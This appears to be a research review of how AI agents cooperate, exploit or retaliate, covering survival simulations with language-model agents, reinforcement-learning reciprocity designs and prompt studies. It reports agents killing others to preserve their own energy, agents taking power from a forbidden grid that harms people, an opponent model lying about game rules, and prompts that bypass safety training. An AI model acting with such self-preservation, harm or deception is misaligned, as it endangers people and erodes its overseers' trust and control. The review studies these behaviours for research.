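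The prompts also influenced the results. They told every agent to survive and have children, and stated that its success depended on the size of its family at the end. The agents did not come up with retaliation on their own, because a detailed memory form they had to fill in instructed them to start planning it if a successful hunter had not shared within three steps.

The agents in all 20 runs used GPT-5-mini. Zhou and colleagues repeated the baseline with Qwen-3.5 and Kimi-K2.5, and kin-focused agents again dominated most runs. They did not report repeating the scarce-food or hidden-type conditions with other models.

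### Starving beside a full lake

An agent can also help others by taking less from a shared supply. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) simulated groups of agents fishing in one lake. Each agent ate a fixed amount per round and starved if its savings fell below zero. Agents could learn from successful members, fine those who took too much and agree on a limit for everyone. A run ended when the fish ran out or when the first agent starved.

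In the model, fish multiply fastest when the lake is half full, so fish left in a nearly full lake add little to the supply. A simplified example shows why restraint can fail. Suppose ten agents share a lake that can hold 1,000 fish, and each agent eats 4 per round and has savings of 20. The lake can replace at most 50 fish per round at a growth rate of 0.2, and at most 150 at a rate of 0.6.

| Each agent takes | Slow-growing lake (0.2) | Fast-growing lake (0.6) |
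|---|---|---|
| **3 per round** | Agents starve in round 21 | Agents starve in round 21 |
| **4 per round** | Lasts indefinitely | Lasts indefinitely |
| **12 per round** | Fish run out in round 12 | Lasts indefinitely |

The most restrained group outlasts the greediest one in the slow lake but not in the fast lake, where its sacrifice helps nobody.

Gupta and colleagues found the same reversal when they ran agents with fixed rules 100 times per condition, using growth rates of 0.2 (harsh) and 0.6 (rich). Altruistic groups outlasted selfish ones in the harsh environment. Selfish groups outlasted altruistic ones in the rich environment because they did not starve from harvesting too little. Mixed groups did best in the rich environment because their members started with a wider range of habits and could find and copy good ones more quickly.

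The researchers then ran the agents on seven language models, with ten trials of up to 50 rounds per condition. Altruistic agents started with norms such as preserving the lake for future generations, and selfish agents with norms such as catching as much as possible while fish were abundant. In the harsh environment, altruistic groups lasted longer with Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, but groups using smaller models collapsed early regardless of their norms. In the rich environment, groups using the smaller models often lasted longer with selfish norms, and the altruistic groups sometimes starved.

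In the rich environment, differences between models accounted for 28 percent of the variation in survival time, while the starting mix of altruistic and selfish agents accounted for only 2 percent. DeepSeek-R1 adjusted its fishing targets early, cautiously raised them after round 40, and often reached the 50-round cap. GPT-4o barely changed its targets and lasted about 30 rounds. An agent that limits itself for the sake of others therefore has to check whether they benefit.

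Each run ended with the first death, so these survival times do not show how many agents would have starved. One agent that took too little could end a run even if the other nine were doing well.

### Two agents without food

Unlike Zhou and Gupta and their colleagues, who assigned morals to their agents, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) gave theirs neither morals nor a goal in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* The agents lived on a grid inspired by Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which simple agents compete for food. They learned from the prompt that moving used 2 units of energy and staying put used 1, that they would die if they ran out, and that they could share energy or kill a nearby agent to take its energy. When food was plentiful, many shared and reproduced without instructions to do so.

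The researchers then placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. If both stood still, they could last about 20 steps. An agent that immediately killed the other could last about twice as long.

In a second test, the agents had instructions to collect treasure to the north within 20 steps. On one version of the map, the route crossed poison, and the prompt warned that an agent stepping on it would "die soon". Masumori and Ikegami report percentages without stating the number of trials, but every percentage is a multiple of one sixth. The standard deviations for the number of gifts also fit six trials exactly. The table therefore gives their results as trials out of six:

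| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked when told it was a game | Obeyed despite the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **GPT-4.1** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| **GPT-4.1-mini** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| **Claude 3.5 Haiku** | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

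The attack rate of more than 80 percent in the paper's abstract comes from five trials with GPT-4o. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models behave more aggressively, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in this test.

Sharing was less beneficial here than in the donation game, because a gift moved energy from one agent to the other without creating any, so b was equal to c. Reciprocal help benefits the helper only if w is above c/b, which was impossible here because c/b was 1 and w is a probability. An agent that kept its energy may simply have seen nothing to gain from sharing. Attacking is stronger evidence of self-preservation, although some attacks may have been retaliation. In one of the two attacks that the researchers quote, the attacker noted that the other agent had already attacked it.

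Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" reduced GPT-4o's attacks from five of six trials to one of six. Masumori and Ikegami take this as a sign that the earlier attacks reflected a real survival instinct and not an attempt to win a game. This is reasonable, because a model that attacked only to win should have stayed at least as aggressive when told it was playing. But GPT-4o may also have been role-playing in both versions, acting out a desperate struggle suggested by the original prompt and a friendly game suggested by the new sentence. If the added sentence had no effect, a difference at least this large would still arise by chance about 8 percent of the time.

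The poison results are ambiguous too. Seven of the eight models followed the instruction in all six trials when the route was safe, while GPT-4o-mini did so in three. With poison in the way, four models obeyed in only two trials. But the models that always obeyed advanced only about 7 steps into the lethal terrain on average, compared with about 13 or 14 on the safe route, which suggests that they died before reaching the treasure. An agent that expected to die on the way had no way to complete the task, so it may have turned back because it rightly judged the task impossible, not because it preferred to survive.

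### A power supply that harms people

*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) describes DECIDE-SIM, a simulation in which every agent could survive without doing harm. Four copies of the same model had to last 13 turns, and each lost 1 unit of power per turn. They could draw up to 5 units at a time from a shared battery or give power to one another. They could also take 10 units from a forbidden grid that supplied hospitals and homes. The prompt described taking this power as a major ethical violation that directly harmed people.

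Each of the four agents needed 12.5 units to last the whole simulation. In the scarcity condition, each started with 10 and the shared battery held another 10, so all four could survive if each drew exactly 2.5. Each agent started with 15 units under moderate supply and 30 under abundance, enough to survive without drawing anything.

The researchers ran 11 models ten times in each condition. The table shows how often the four agents together used the forbidden grid, on average per run:

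| Model | Abundance | Moderate supply | Scarcity | Agents surviving scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude 3.5 Haiku** | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 45% |
| **Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B** | 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 40% |
| **Qwen 2.5 7B** | 3.9 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 50% |
| **Mistral Nemo** | 4.8 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 75% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 67.5% |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 7.9 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 92.5% |
| **Gemma 3 27B** | 12.2 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 92.5% |
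| **DeepSeek-R1 70B (distilled)** | 18.0 | 23.2 | 21.0 | 97.5% |
| **Qwen 2.5 72B** | 19.7 | 27.6 | 31.3 | 100% |
| **o4-mini** | 26.6 | 30.8 | 34.2 | 100% |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | 24.7 | 34.3 | 36.0 | 100% |

Scarcity made some models behave worse. Gemini 2.0 Flash used the grid about 46 percent more often under scarcity than under abundance, and Qwen 2.5 72B about 59 percent more often. Six of the 11 models did not change their behavior significantly with the supply.

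The need to survive explains only a small part of this. Under scarcity, one use of the grid gave an agent more than enough power to survive, so four uses per run would have saved the whole group even if no agent had used the battery. Gemini 2.0 Flash used the grid nine times that often. It also used the grid almost 25 times per run under abundance, where no agent needed extra power.

The models that avoided the grid did not cooperate well either. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never harmed people, but fewer than half of its agents survived scarcity. The totals imply that its groups emptied the battery, so they must have divided the power unevenly. For example, if two agents take 5 units each, nothing is left for the other two. Across all models, agents almost never gave power away. The prompt may have contributed to this, because it warned agents that every turn spent talking used power and urged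 them to act instead of negotiating for too long.

### Simulated guilt

Mohammadi and Yavari also tested a way to restrain the two models they considered among the most antisocial. Their program kept a guilt score for each agent, which rose by 10 when the agent used the forbidden grid and fell by 1 each turn. While the score was high, the agent's next prompt included a message that it felt guilty and wanted to put things right. A second score rose when agents gave or received power or spent time at the discussion table, and produced a message about satisfaction and connection. In another version, the agent also kept a written memory of each violation and the guilt that followed. They compared these versions with a fixed instruction that described the same feelings in advance.

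| Forbidden uses per run | Gemini 2.0 Flash, abundance | Gemini 2.0 Flash, scarcity | Qwen 2.5 72B, abundance | Qwen 2.5 72B, scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No regulation** | 24.7 | 36.0 | 19.7 | 31.3 |
| **Fixed instruction** | 2.7 | 8.5 | 1.8 | 20.8 |
| **Messages after the act** | 4.8 | 8.2 | 3.6 | 6.9 |
| **Messages and memory** | 3.9 | 5.7 | 0.9 | 3.9 |

Under scarcity, the messages reduced Gemini's forbidden uses by 77 percent. The paper's figure of 54 percent is a drop in percentage points, as the share of turns in which agents used the grid fell from 69 to about 15 percent. The guilt message accounted for most of the reduction. Without it, Gemini went back to 33.1 uses per run, while removing only the satisfaction message left it at 8.8.

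The advantage over a fixed instruction was less consistent. Under scarcity, it was large for Qwen but close to zero for Gemini. Under abundance, the fixed instruction worked better than the messages alone for both models. The weakness of the fixed instruction was that some agents anticipated their guilt and decided to use the grid first, then make amends by giving power to others.

### Survival drive or role-play

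Masumori and Ikegami suggest that models learn survival-oriented habits from human writing. Of the four simulations, theirs provides the best evidence for this because their prompt gave the agents no goal. They also saw similar behaviour in preliminary tests that replaced "attack and kill" with milder wording. DECIDE-SIM is much weaker evidence for an unprompted drive, since Mohammadi and Yavari told each agent that its primary goal was to survive. The same prompt prohibited using the grid, so agents that used it were choosing between a stated goal and a stated prohibition.

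The energy and poison tests seem to measure different tendencies, or perhaps how each model interpreted each situation. If a general survival drive explained the results, the models that attacked for energy should also have avoided the poison. GPT-4o did both, but Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of its trials and walked into the poison every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in five trials and avoided the poison in four, while GPT-4.1-mini never attacked and usually avoided the poison.

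Small changes in the text also changed the behaviour greatly. One sentence about a game nearly ended GPT-4o's attacks, and a message about guilt stopped most of Gemini 2.0 Flash's use of the forbidden grid. *Survival Games* (2025) describes a similar effect in a simulation where two humans and a robot run by a language model competed for food. DeepSeek models often hoarded resources, while OpenAI models showed more restraint. Prompts designed to bypass safety training made unethical acts more common even among the restrained models, and cooperative prompts made such acts less common.

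This sensitivity suggests role-play rather than a fixed drive, but it does not rule out a learned tendency that some prompts bring out and others suppress. Masumori and Ikegami describe their results as evidence of "genuine survival instincts", yet they leave open whether the models form real goals or reproduce patterns from their training. Knowing which is true would help predict what an agent will do in a new situation, but a model that plays a desperate survivor while controlling real resources can do the same damage as one that wants to survive.

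Newer models have replaced all those in these simulations, so the rates describe those particular models, not language models in general. A better test on current models would keep the same gains and losses but remove words such as "die" and "kill", and run dozens of trials per version instead of six. It would also include a task that the agent could complete only by giving up its own existence, so that an agent that turned back could not be doing so for the sake of the task.

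## Building altruism or reciprocity into agents that learn

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns its strategy by trial and error. The designer supplies a reward, a number the agent receives after each action, and the agent gradually does more of whatever led to higher rewards. The learned strategy is called a policy, a rule that picks an action in every situation. Many agents also learn Q-values, which estimate how much reward will eventually follow from each possible action.

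Two agents that each learn from their own payoff usually end up defecting. At first both act more or less at random. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperating then earns an average of 0.5 per round and defecting earns 1.5, so both drift towards defection. A partner that played tit-for-tat would make cooperation worthwhile, but neither agent has had a reason to learn tit-for-tat. Agents that remember earlier rounds can reciprocate, but they can still get stuck defecting, because an agent that starts cooperating with a constant defector loses 1 point per round.

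### A weight on the other agent's reward

The simplest remedy is to change what the agent learns from. Let its reward be

own payoff + α × partner's payoff

Cooperating lowers the agent's own payoff by c and raises its partner's by b, whatever the partner does. It therefore increases the reward whenever αb > c, or

α > c / b

In the running example, α must be above one third, the same threshold that applies to the continuation probability for tit-for-tat. With α = 1/2, the rewards are these:

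| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 | 0.5 |
| **Agent defects** | 2.5 | 0 |

The agent's reward is 0.5 higher when it cooperates, whether the other player cooperates or defects, so it learns to cooperate with everyone, including exploiters. More training will not change this, because the agent receives a reward of +0.5 for each round in which an exploiter takes 1 point from it.

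In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) trained agents with α = 1 in a game called Coins. Two players move around a 5 × 5 board collecting coins in two colours, one for each player. Any coin gives 1 point to whoever picks it up, but if it is the other player's colour, that player loses 2. An agent that leaves such a coin alone gives up 1 point to save the other player 2, so it will do this only if α is above one half.

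Two selfish learners grabbed everything and averaged 2 points each, while two altruistic learners took only their own colour and averaged 68. When an altruistic learner met a selfish one, the altruistic learner scored about −56 and the selfish one about 109.

Psychologists describe the same kind of preference as an angle θ, which they call social value orientation. The agent multiplies its own payoff by cos θ and its partner's by sin θ, so an agent at 0 degrees is selfish and one at 45 degrees weights both payoffs equally, as in the Coins experiment. The weight α equals tan θ. In the running example, the agent cooperates unconditionally when θ is above about 18 degrees.

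Inequity aversion instead penalizes the agent for gaps between its payoff and its partner's. Suppose its reward is its own payoff minus half of any gap, whoever is ahead. Defecting against a cooperator earns 3 but opens a gap of 4, for a reward of 1, while cooperating earns 2 with no gap. Against a defector, cooperating earns −1 and leaves the agent 4 behind, for a reward of −3, while defecting earns 0 with no gap. The agent therefore gets the most reward by matching its partner's choice, which makes it reciprocal even in a single round.

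That protects it from exploiters but brings back the original learning problem. Against a partner that acts at random, this agent averages −0.5 by cooperating and 0.5 by defecting, so two untrained agents playing each other could still learn to defect.

Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, object that agents with altruistic or inequity-averse rewards cannot regulate less generous partners. This is true of agents that place a fixed positive weight on a partner's reward, but too strong for inequity-averse agents, which do withhold help. However, nothing in an inequity-averse agent's reward encourages it to draw a partner back into cooperation.

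### Switching between two learned policies

Lerer and Peysakhovich used their altruistic learners as one half of a reciprocal agent, which they named approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT). Ordinary tit-for-tat needs a move labelled "defect" to copy, but Coins has no such move. Players only take steps on a board, and whether a step is hostile depends on where the coins are.

The designer first trains one pair of agents on the sum of both players' points, which produces a cooperative policy, and a second pair selfishly, which produces a defecting policy. When amTFT meets a new partner, it starts with the cooperative policy and compares each of the partner's moves with the one the cooperative policy would have made in the partner's place. If the two moves differ, amTFT simulates the rest of the game many times from each, with both players cooperating afterwards. The average difference in the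 partner's points is the "debit", an estimate of what the partner gained by deviating.

amTFT adds up the partner's debits until the total passes a threshold. It then computes how many turns of the defecting policy would make the partner lose more than it gained, defects for that many turns, resets the total to zero and cooperates again. In the donation game, a partner gains 1 by defecting once and loses 2 in each round of mutual defection, so one round is enough. If the designer wants the penalty to exceed three times the gain, two rounds are needed.

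The table shows average scores in Coins. Grim is a Coins version of grim trigger in which any move that differs from the cooperative policy's choice counts as a defection.

| Agent | With its own kind | Against a selfish agent | What a partner gains by cooperating instead of being selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Altruistic** | 68 | −56 | −41 |
| **Selfish** | 2 | 2 | −58 |
| **amTFT** | 63 | −14 | 33 |
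| **Grim** | 2 | 2 | −59 |

Only amTFT made cooperation the better choice for its partner. Grim failed because it treated every unexpected step as a betrayal, even though many routes to a coin are equally harmless. amTFT measured gains, so it could ignore steps that made no difference. The ranking was similar in a version of Pong that the agents learned to play from the screen image, where a player lost 2 points whenever its opponent won one. Two amTFT agents lost 2 points each, compared with 7 each for two selfish agents.

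Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained new selfish learners against fixed partners in Coins. These agents learned to exploit an altruistic partner but to cooperate with amTFT. A partner that keeps exploiting amTFT can still gain a little each time it returns to cooperation, so Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest lengthening the penalty each time, much as Gradual does. amTFT's simulations use a lot of computing power during play and require a working model of the game and of the partner's payoffs.

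### Rewarding an agent for answering influence

The agents of Zhou, Hong and Kao, called Reciprocators, learn a single policy and go on learning while they play. Their extra reward depends on influence. Y's influence on X is the difference between the return X expects after Y's actual move and the return X would expect on average, given how Y usually behaves. X keeps a balance, which rises by Y's influence on X and falls by X's influence on Y. In each step X then receives

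extra reward = balance so far × X's influence on Y now

Suppose X and Y have each been cooperating half the time in the donation game, and ignore effects on later rounds. Help from either is then worth 1.5 more than the other expected, and a refusal 1.5 less. If Y helps and X refuses, the balance is 1.5 − (−1.5) = 3. In the next round, X gains an extra 4.5 for helping and loses 4.5 for refusing, which outweighs the cost of 1 for helping. If Y had refused and X had helped, the signs would be reversed and X would learn to retaliate.

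The balance resembles Sen's, except that refusals count too and Reciprocators compare a favour with the other agent's usual behaviour rather than with doing nothing. If Y always helps, its help is no better than expected, so its influence falls to zero and X's reward for repaying it fades. Zhou, Hong and Kao observed a repeating cycle as a result. After training a selfish learner to cooperate, the Reciprocator began to exploit it. The learner then defected more, the balance took effect again, and the pair returned to cooperation.

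The researchers also tested Reciprocators against opponent-shaping learners, which choose actions for their effect on what the other agent will learn. LOLA does this by calculating the opponent's next learning step. M-MAML learns a starting policy that takes both agents' later learning steps into account, and MFOS practises over many complete training runs against opponents that it can reset. In the version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma used here, constant cooperation earns each agent −1 per round and constant defection −2:

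| Partner | A naive selfish learner earns | Its partner earns | A Reciprocator earns | Its partner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner** | −1.98 | −1.98 | −1.03 | −1.06 |
| **LOLA** | −1.52 | −1.30 | −1.05 | −1.08 |
| **M-MAML** | −1.28 | −1.25 | −1.05 | −1.13 |
| **MFOS** | −1.88 | −0.65 | −1.06 | −0.98 |

MFOS exploited the naive learner heavily and the Reciprocator only slightly. These runs used an exact formula for the expected payoffs, which removes much of the noise a learner would normally face. A Reciprocator also has to see every agent's actions and rewards, and its designer has to set the weight of the extra reward by hand.

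### Varied partners

Since 2025, researchers have tried to get reciprocity with less inside information. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) kept the agents' rewards selfish but changed their partners. The agents were sequence models, networks that read the whole history of a match and so can adjust to a partner without further training. Each agent played half of its 100-round matches against another learner and half against a simple program with five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first move and one for each possible result of the previous round. Nobody told the agent which kind of partner it had.

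The learners came to cooperate with one another under both training algorithms the researchers tried. When the researchers removed the random programs, or told each agent whom it was facing, the learners ended up defecting against one another.

The explanation involves the kind of extortion that Press and Dyson described, in which an agent returns only some favours. An agent that faces varied partners has to work out what each one is doing and adapt within the match. This leaves it open to extortion, because it will accept unequal terms if they beat mutual defection. Weis and colleagues checked this by freezing an adaptive agent and training a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort. When they trained two extortionate agents against each other, both became more cooperative because each pressured the other to cooperate.

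This design requires the least information, since each agent uses only its own rewards and what it saw in the match. The agents are not altruistic, because they learn the best response to whoever they meet, and the best response to a partner that always cooperates is to defect. The experiments covered only the repeated prisoner's dilemma with small networks.

### Training language models to resist exploitation

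Language models learn first from human writing and often cooperate before any special training. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with ordinary selfish reinforcement learning in three games, and all ended up greedy.

Their most demanding game, Trust-and-Split, requires agents to communicate. In every round, each agent privately draws rock, paper or scissors. The agent with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10 points, and the other values them at 1. The agents exchange one message each and then claim coins. If the claims add up to more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to the claims. Honest agents that always let the agent with the winning hand take all the coins average 50 points each per round. Two agents that always claim everything get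 five coins each and average 27.5 points.

To train a reciprocal agent, Piche and colleagues adapted a method called Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than the average alternative. Ordinary training makes an action more likely in proportion to the agent's own advantage. Advantage Alignment adds a second term:

own advantage now + β × partner's advantage now × own recent advantages

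Training reinforces actions that help the partner when the agent has been doing well lately, and actions that hurt the partner when the agent has been doing badly. This is close to the Reciprocator's product of balance and influence, but here the term matters only in training, so the finished model needs no access to anyone's rewards.

The table gives average points per round in Trust-and-Split for versions of Qwen 2.5 7B:

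| Trained on | With its own kind | Against a greedy agent | The greedy agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Own reward (greedy)** | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| **Sum of both rewards (altruistic)** | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| **Advantage Alignment (reciprocal)** | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Based on these averages, greedy agents would outscore altruistic agents in a population where the two meet at random, whatever the proportion of each. Against reciprocal agents, greedy agents would stay ahead only while reciprocal agents make up less than about 10 percent of the population. The reciprocal agents were not entirely fair, though, since they earned 44.9 points per round with altruistic partners, who earned 37.1.

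A harder test is to train an opponent to beat the finished model. Piche and colleagues first did this to GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that they ran with little reasoning and had not trained for the game. After about 50 training steps, the opponent began to exploit it, partly by lying about the rules. For instance, when the opponent held scissors against rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock, and the larger model gave in. An opponent trained the same way against the reciprocal model learned to cooperate.

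The training is fragile. Two of the eight reciprocal runs produced greedy agents, and in all three attempts with a different model, Olmo 3 7B, the model ended up producing malformed text. In a second game, where agents divided several kinds of item without talking, the method worked only if the model also practised against older versions of itself. Without that practice, its average score fell from 111 points to 83, about what greedy agents earn. Prompting an untrained model to play something like tit-for-tat took much less compute, but it worked in the prisoner's dilemma and not in the two negotiation games.

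### Guessing what the other agent wants

Advantage Alignment still uses the partner's rewards during training, which a rival company is unlikely to share. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with an estimate. The agent learns its own Q-values and a model of how its partner responds to each of its actions. It then estimates how an action affects the partner by calculating what the same situation would be worth to itself in the partner's position.

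The agent simultaneously learns a cooperative policy, by adding this estimate to its own Q-values, and an adversarial policy, by subtracting it. It switches between them based on a running total of evidence about its partner's cooperation, a method Morri and colleagues simplified from amTFT. The adversarial policy goes further than amTFT's selfish policy because it can include costly punishment.

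Morri and colleagues report that one such agent can draw ordinary selfish learners into cooperation, even while both are still learning. Groups using only the cooperative policy also learned faster than learners that shared their rewards. The guess depends on the two agents having the same actions and ranking outcomes in the same order, though the sizes of their payoffs may differ. At the depot, an X that wants speed would keep rushing packets for a Y that wants to save fuel. The method handles only two agents, so it doesn't have to work out which of several others failed to cooperate.

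### Learners under reputation norms

Learners in large populations can use reputations to decide whom to help. Chiva Gil (2026), in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, simulated 500 Q-learners, agents that estimate Q-values and usually choose the action with the highest. Random pairs played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, and each agent saw only its own and its partner's reputation, good or bad. A central authority then updated reputations under one of five norms:

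| Norm | Helping a good agent | Refusing a good agent | Helping a bad agent | Refusing a bad agent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stern Judging** | good | bad | bad | good | Cooperation |
| **Simple Standing** | good | bad | good | good | Cooperation |
| **Image Score** | good | bad | good | bad | Defection |
| **Shunning** | good | bad | bad | bad | Defection |
| **All Bad** | bad | bad | bad | bad | Defection |

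The norms that worked differ from those that failed in how they judge an agent that refuses to help a bad one. Under Stern Judging and Simple Standing, an agent can refuse to help an exploiter and keep its good reputation, much as contrite tit-for-tat allows justified defection. Under Image Score, the same refusal damages the agent's reputation, so an agent that retaliates loses future help.

Agents that helped only partners with good reputations competed with defectors for a while, but once there were enough of them, the other agents quickly adopted the same strategy and cooperation spread. This took fewer agents under the Stern Judging norm. The details of the learning algorithm also affected whether a population reached this point before defectors took over, which may explain why earlier studies were more pessimistic about whether reputation helps learning agents cooperate. These results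 are preliminary, come from a three-page summary of a doctoral project, and assume that reputations are public and that all agents agree on them.

*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) reports that when agents almost always know their partner's reputation, eight cooperative strategies are stable under their matching norms if the discount factor is above c/b. The discount factor is the weight a learner gives to a reward one step later, so an agent that gives future rewards too little weight will not protect its reputation.

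Someone also has to choose the norm, and this can be another learning agent. In *Learning social norms of cooperation under limited observability* (Pires, Chiva Gil and Santos, 2026), such an agent watched a sample of interactions in a simulated population, picked the norm for the next ones and received a higher reward the more the population cooperated. It learned to sustain high cooperation, but its estimates of the population's strategies became less certain when it saw fewer interactions. Agents that invent their own norm can arrive at an odd one. In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), agents helped partners with higher scores more often, yet their learned rule lowered a partner's score after cooperation and raised it after defection.

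### When altruistic preferences evolve

In all these designs a person chose the reward, but Salahshour and Couzin (2025) let it evolve in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas via Rational Reciprocity*. Each agent in their model puts weight δ on its partner's payoff and 1 − δ on its own, so δ = 1/4 corresponds to α = 1/3. Agents know each other's δ exactly and play an equilibrium, a pair of choices in which neither agent can increase its weighted payoff by changing its choice alone. But they reproduce according to their actual payoffs, so concern for others brings no direct advantage.

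An agent will cooperate with a cooperator if δ is above (T − R)/(T − S), and with a defector if δ is above (P − S)/(T − S). With T = 5, R = 4.5, P = 1 and S = 0, the two thresholds are 0.1 and 0.2. An agent between them cooperates only if its partner does. It has an altruistic objective and behaves reciprocally. These are the payoffs to the agent on the left in a single meeting:

| | Against δ = 0.5 | Against δ = 0.15 | Against δ = 0 |
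|---|---|---|---|
| **Altruistic (δ = 0.5)** | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| **Conditional (δ = 0.15)** | 4.5 | 2.6 | 1 |
| **Selfish (δ = 0)** | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Caring more about others can benefit an agent because it changes how others behave. A conditional agent defects against a selfish partner but cooperates with an altruistic one, whose cooperation it can count on. Two conditional agents are less sure that the other will cooperate, and in the model's equilibrium each cooperates only half the time.

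Salahshour and Couzin started with 10,000 selfish agents and allowed occasional mutations in δ. Cooperation evolved whenever R was above 4, and the strategies replaced one another in cycles. Conditional agents displaced selfish ones, altruists displaced the conditional agents because mutual suspicion never kept them from cooperating, and selfish agents then returned to exploit the altruists. Tit-for-tat players, altruists and exploiters follow the same kind of cycle when agents sometimes make moves by mistake.

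The paper presents evolved altruism as a solution for every game with two players and two moves, but its prisoner's dilemma results do not fully support this, because defectors took over when R was below 4. In the donation game, the two thresholds are always equal (both are 1/4 in the running example), so no value of δ produces a conditional cooperator and the process cannot start. The process also requires agents to recognise altruism reliably. Having software publish its objective would not guarantee this, since an exploiter could publish a false one.

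### Information, exploitation and cost

The table compares the designs for learning agents by what the agents must know about others, how they deal with an exploiter, and the resources needed to build or run them.

| Design | Must know about others | Against an exploiter | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weight on partner's reward** | Partner's rewards, in training | Keeps helping | Little more than ordinary training |
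| **amTFT** | Partner's rewards in training; its moves and likely gains in play | Loses a little at each return to cooperation | Two policies, and simulations during play |
| **Reciprocator** | Everyone's actions and rewards, while learning | Retaliates; MFOS gained slightly | Estimating influence, and a hand-set weight |
| **Varied partners** | Partner's moves | Learns the best response | A large range of practice partners |
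| **Advantage Alignment** | Partner's advantages, in training | Loses slightly | Repeated runs, since some fail |
| **Reciprocal Q-Augmentation** | Partner's moves, and that its interests are similar | Switches to an adversarial policy | A partner model and two policies |
| **Reputation norms** | Partner's reputation | Refuses it once its reputation is bad | A trusted judge and enough discriminating agents |

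The designs were tested in different games against different opponents, so their scores can't be used to rank them. Trust-and-Split allows a direct comparison of altruism and reciprocity in the same model. Reciprocal agents earned 8.3 fewer points per round than altruistic agents when each type played its own kind, but 8.7 more when each played greedy agents. If an agent's partners are all either its own kind or greedy, the altruistic version earns more only when more than about 51 percent are its own kind. A company that runs every agent in a system can guarantee that share. In an open market, greedy agents earn more than the altruists they exploit, so the greedy agents' owners have no reason to retrain them.

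## Language models as altruistic and reciprocal players

Researchers have to infer a language model's strategy from its moves, because they can't read it in the code as they could with a hand-coded tit-for-tat program. They often let copies of one model play each other, but this reveals little, since two altruistic agents cooperate in every round and so do two tit-for-tat agents. The strategies differ only in how they respond to a defection, and a copy of a cooperative model may never defect.

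A better test gives the model partners that behave differently from it, or changes the payoffs so that cooperation helps nobody. An altruistic agent will keep helping a partner that exploits it. If the model still cooperates in the second case, neither altruism nor reciprocity can explain it, and the model is probably following a habit.

### Telling a model how to play

The simplest way to get an altruistic or selfish player is to ask for one in the prompt. In *The machine psychology of cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2025) tested whether GPT models could act on prompts for altruism, cooperation, competitiveness and selfishness in economic games. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoopEval* that this approach works only if the people who deploy a model want it to cooperate.

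Such an instruction can also have the opposite effect. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) paired copies of five models in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, presented as a criminal interrogation. Each agent received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, it received no penalty and its partner received 10. They multiplied these penalties by ten different factors, from 0.01 to 1,000. Each agent's prompt also contained the line "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish", and neither agent saw the other's line.

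The table shows how many percentage points more often a model cooperated when given the cooperative instruction than when given the selfish one. A negative number means the model cooperated more often when given the selfish instruction.

| Model | All penalties 1 or less | Some penalties above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | −22.2 | +20.7 |
| **GPT-5.4 Nano** | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | −45.6 | +22.4 |
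| **Qwen3-235B** | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| **Grok 4.20** | −44.1 | −30.3 |

Han and colleagues suspect that Qwen and Grok misread whom they were supposed to cooperate with. Someone who "cooperates" in an interrogation usually helps the police, which in this game means betraying the partner. That would explain why the instruction backfired for these two models at every scale, but not why Claude and Gemini reversed their behaviour only when the penalties were small. The prompts had large effects here, though often in the wrong direction, whereas personality prompts had barely changed how models responded to unfair offers in the ultimatum game.

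### Separating reciprocity from habit

All these matches were between copies of the same model, but the different instructions led to many defections, so the records include each model's responses to them. For each model, Han and colleagues estimated the probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The table gives these probabilities for tit-for-tat and for an agent that always repeats its own last move.

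| Previous round | Tit-for-tat | Repeats its own move |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperated** | 1 | 1 |
| **Only the agent cooperated** | 0 | 1 |
| **Only the partner cooperated** | 1 | 0 |
| **Both defected** | 0 | 0 |

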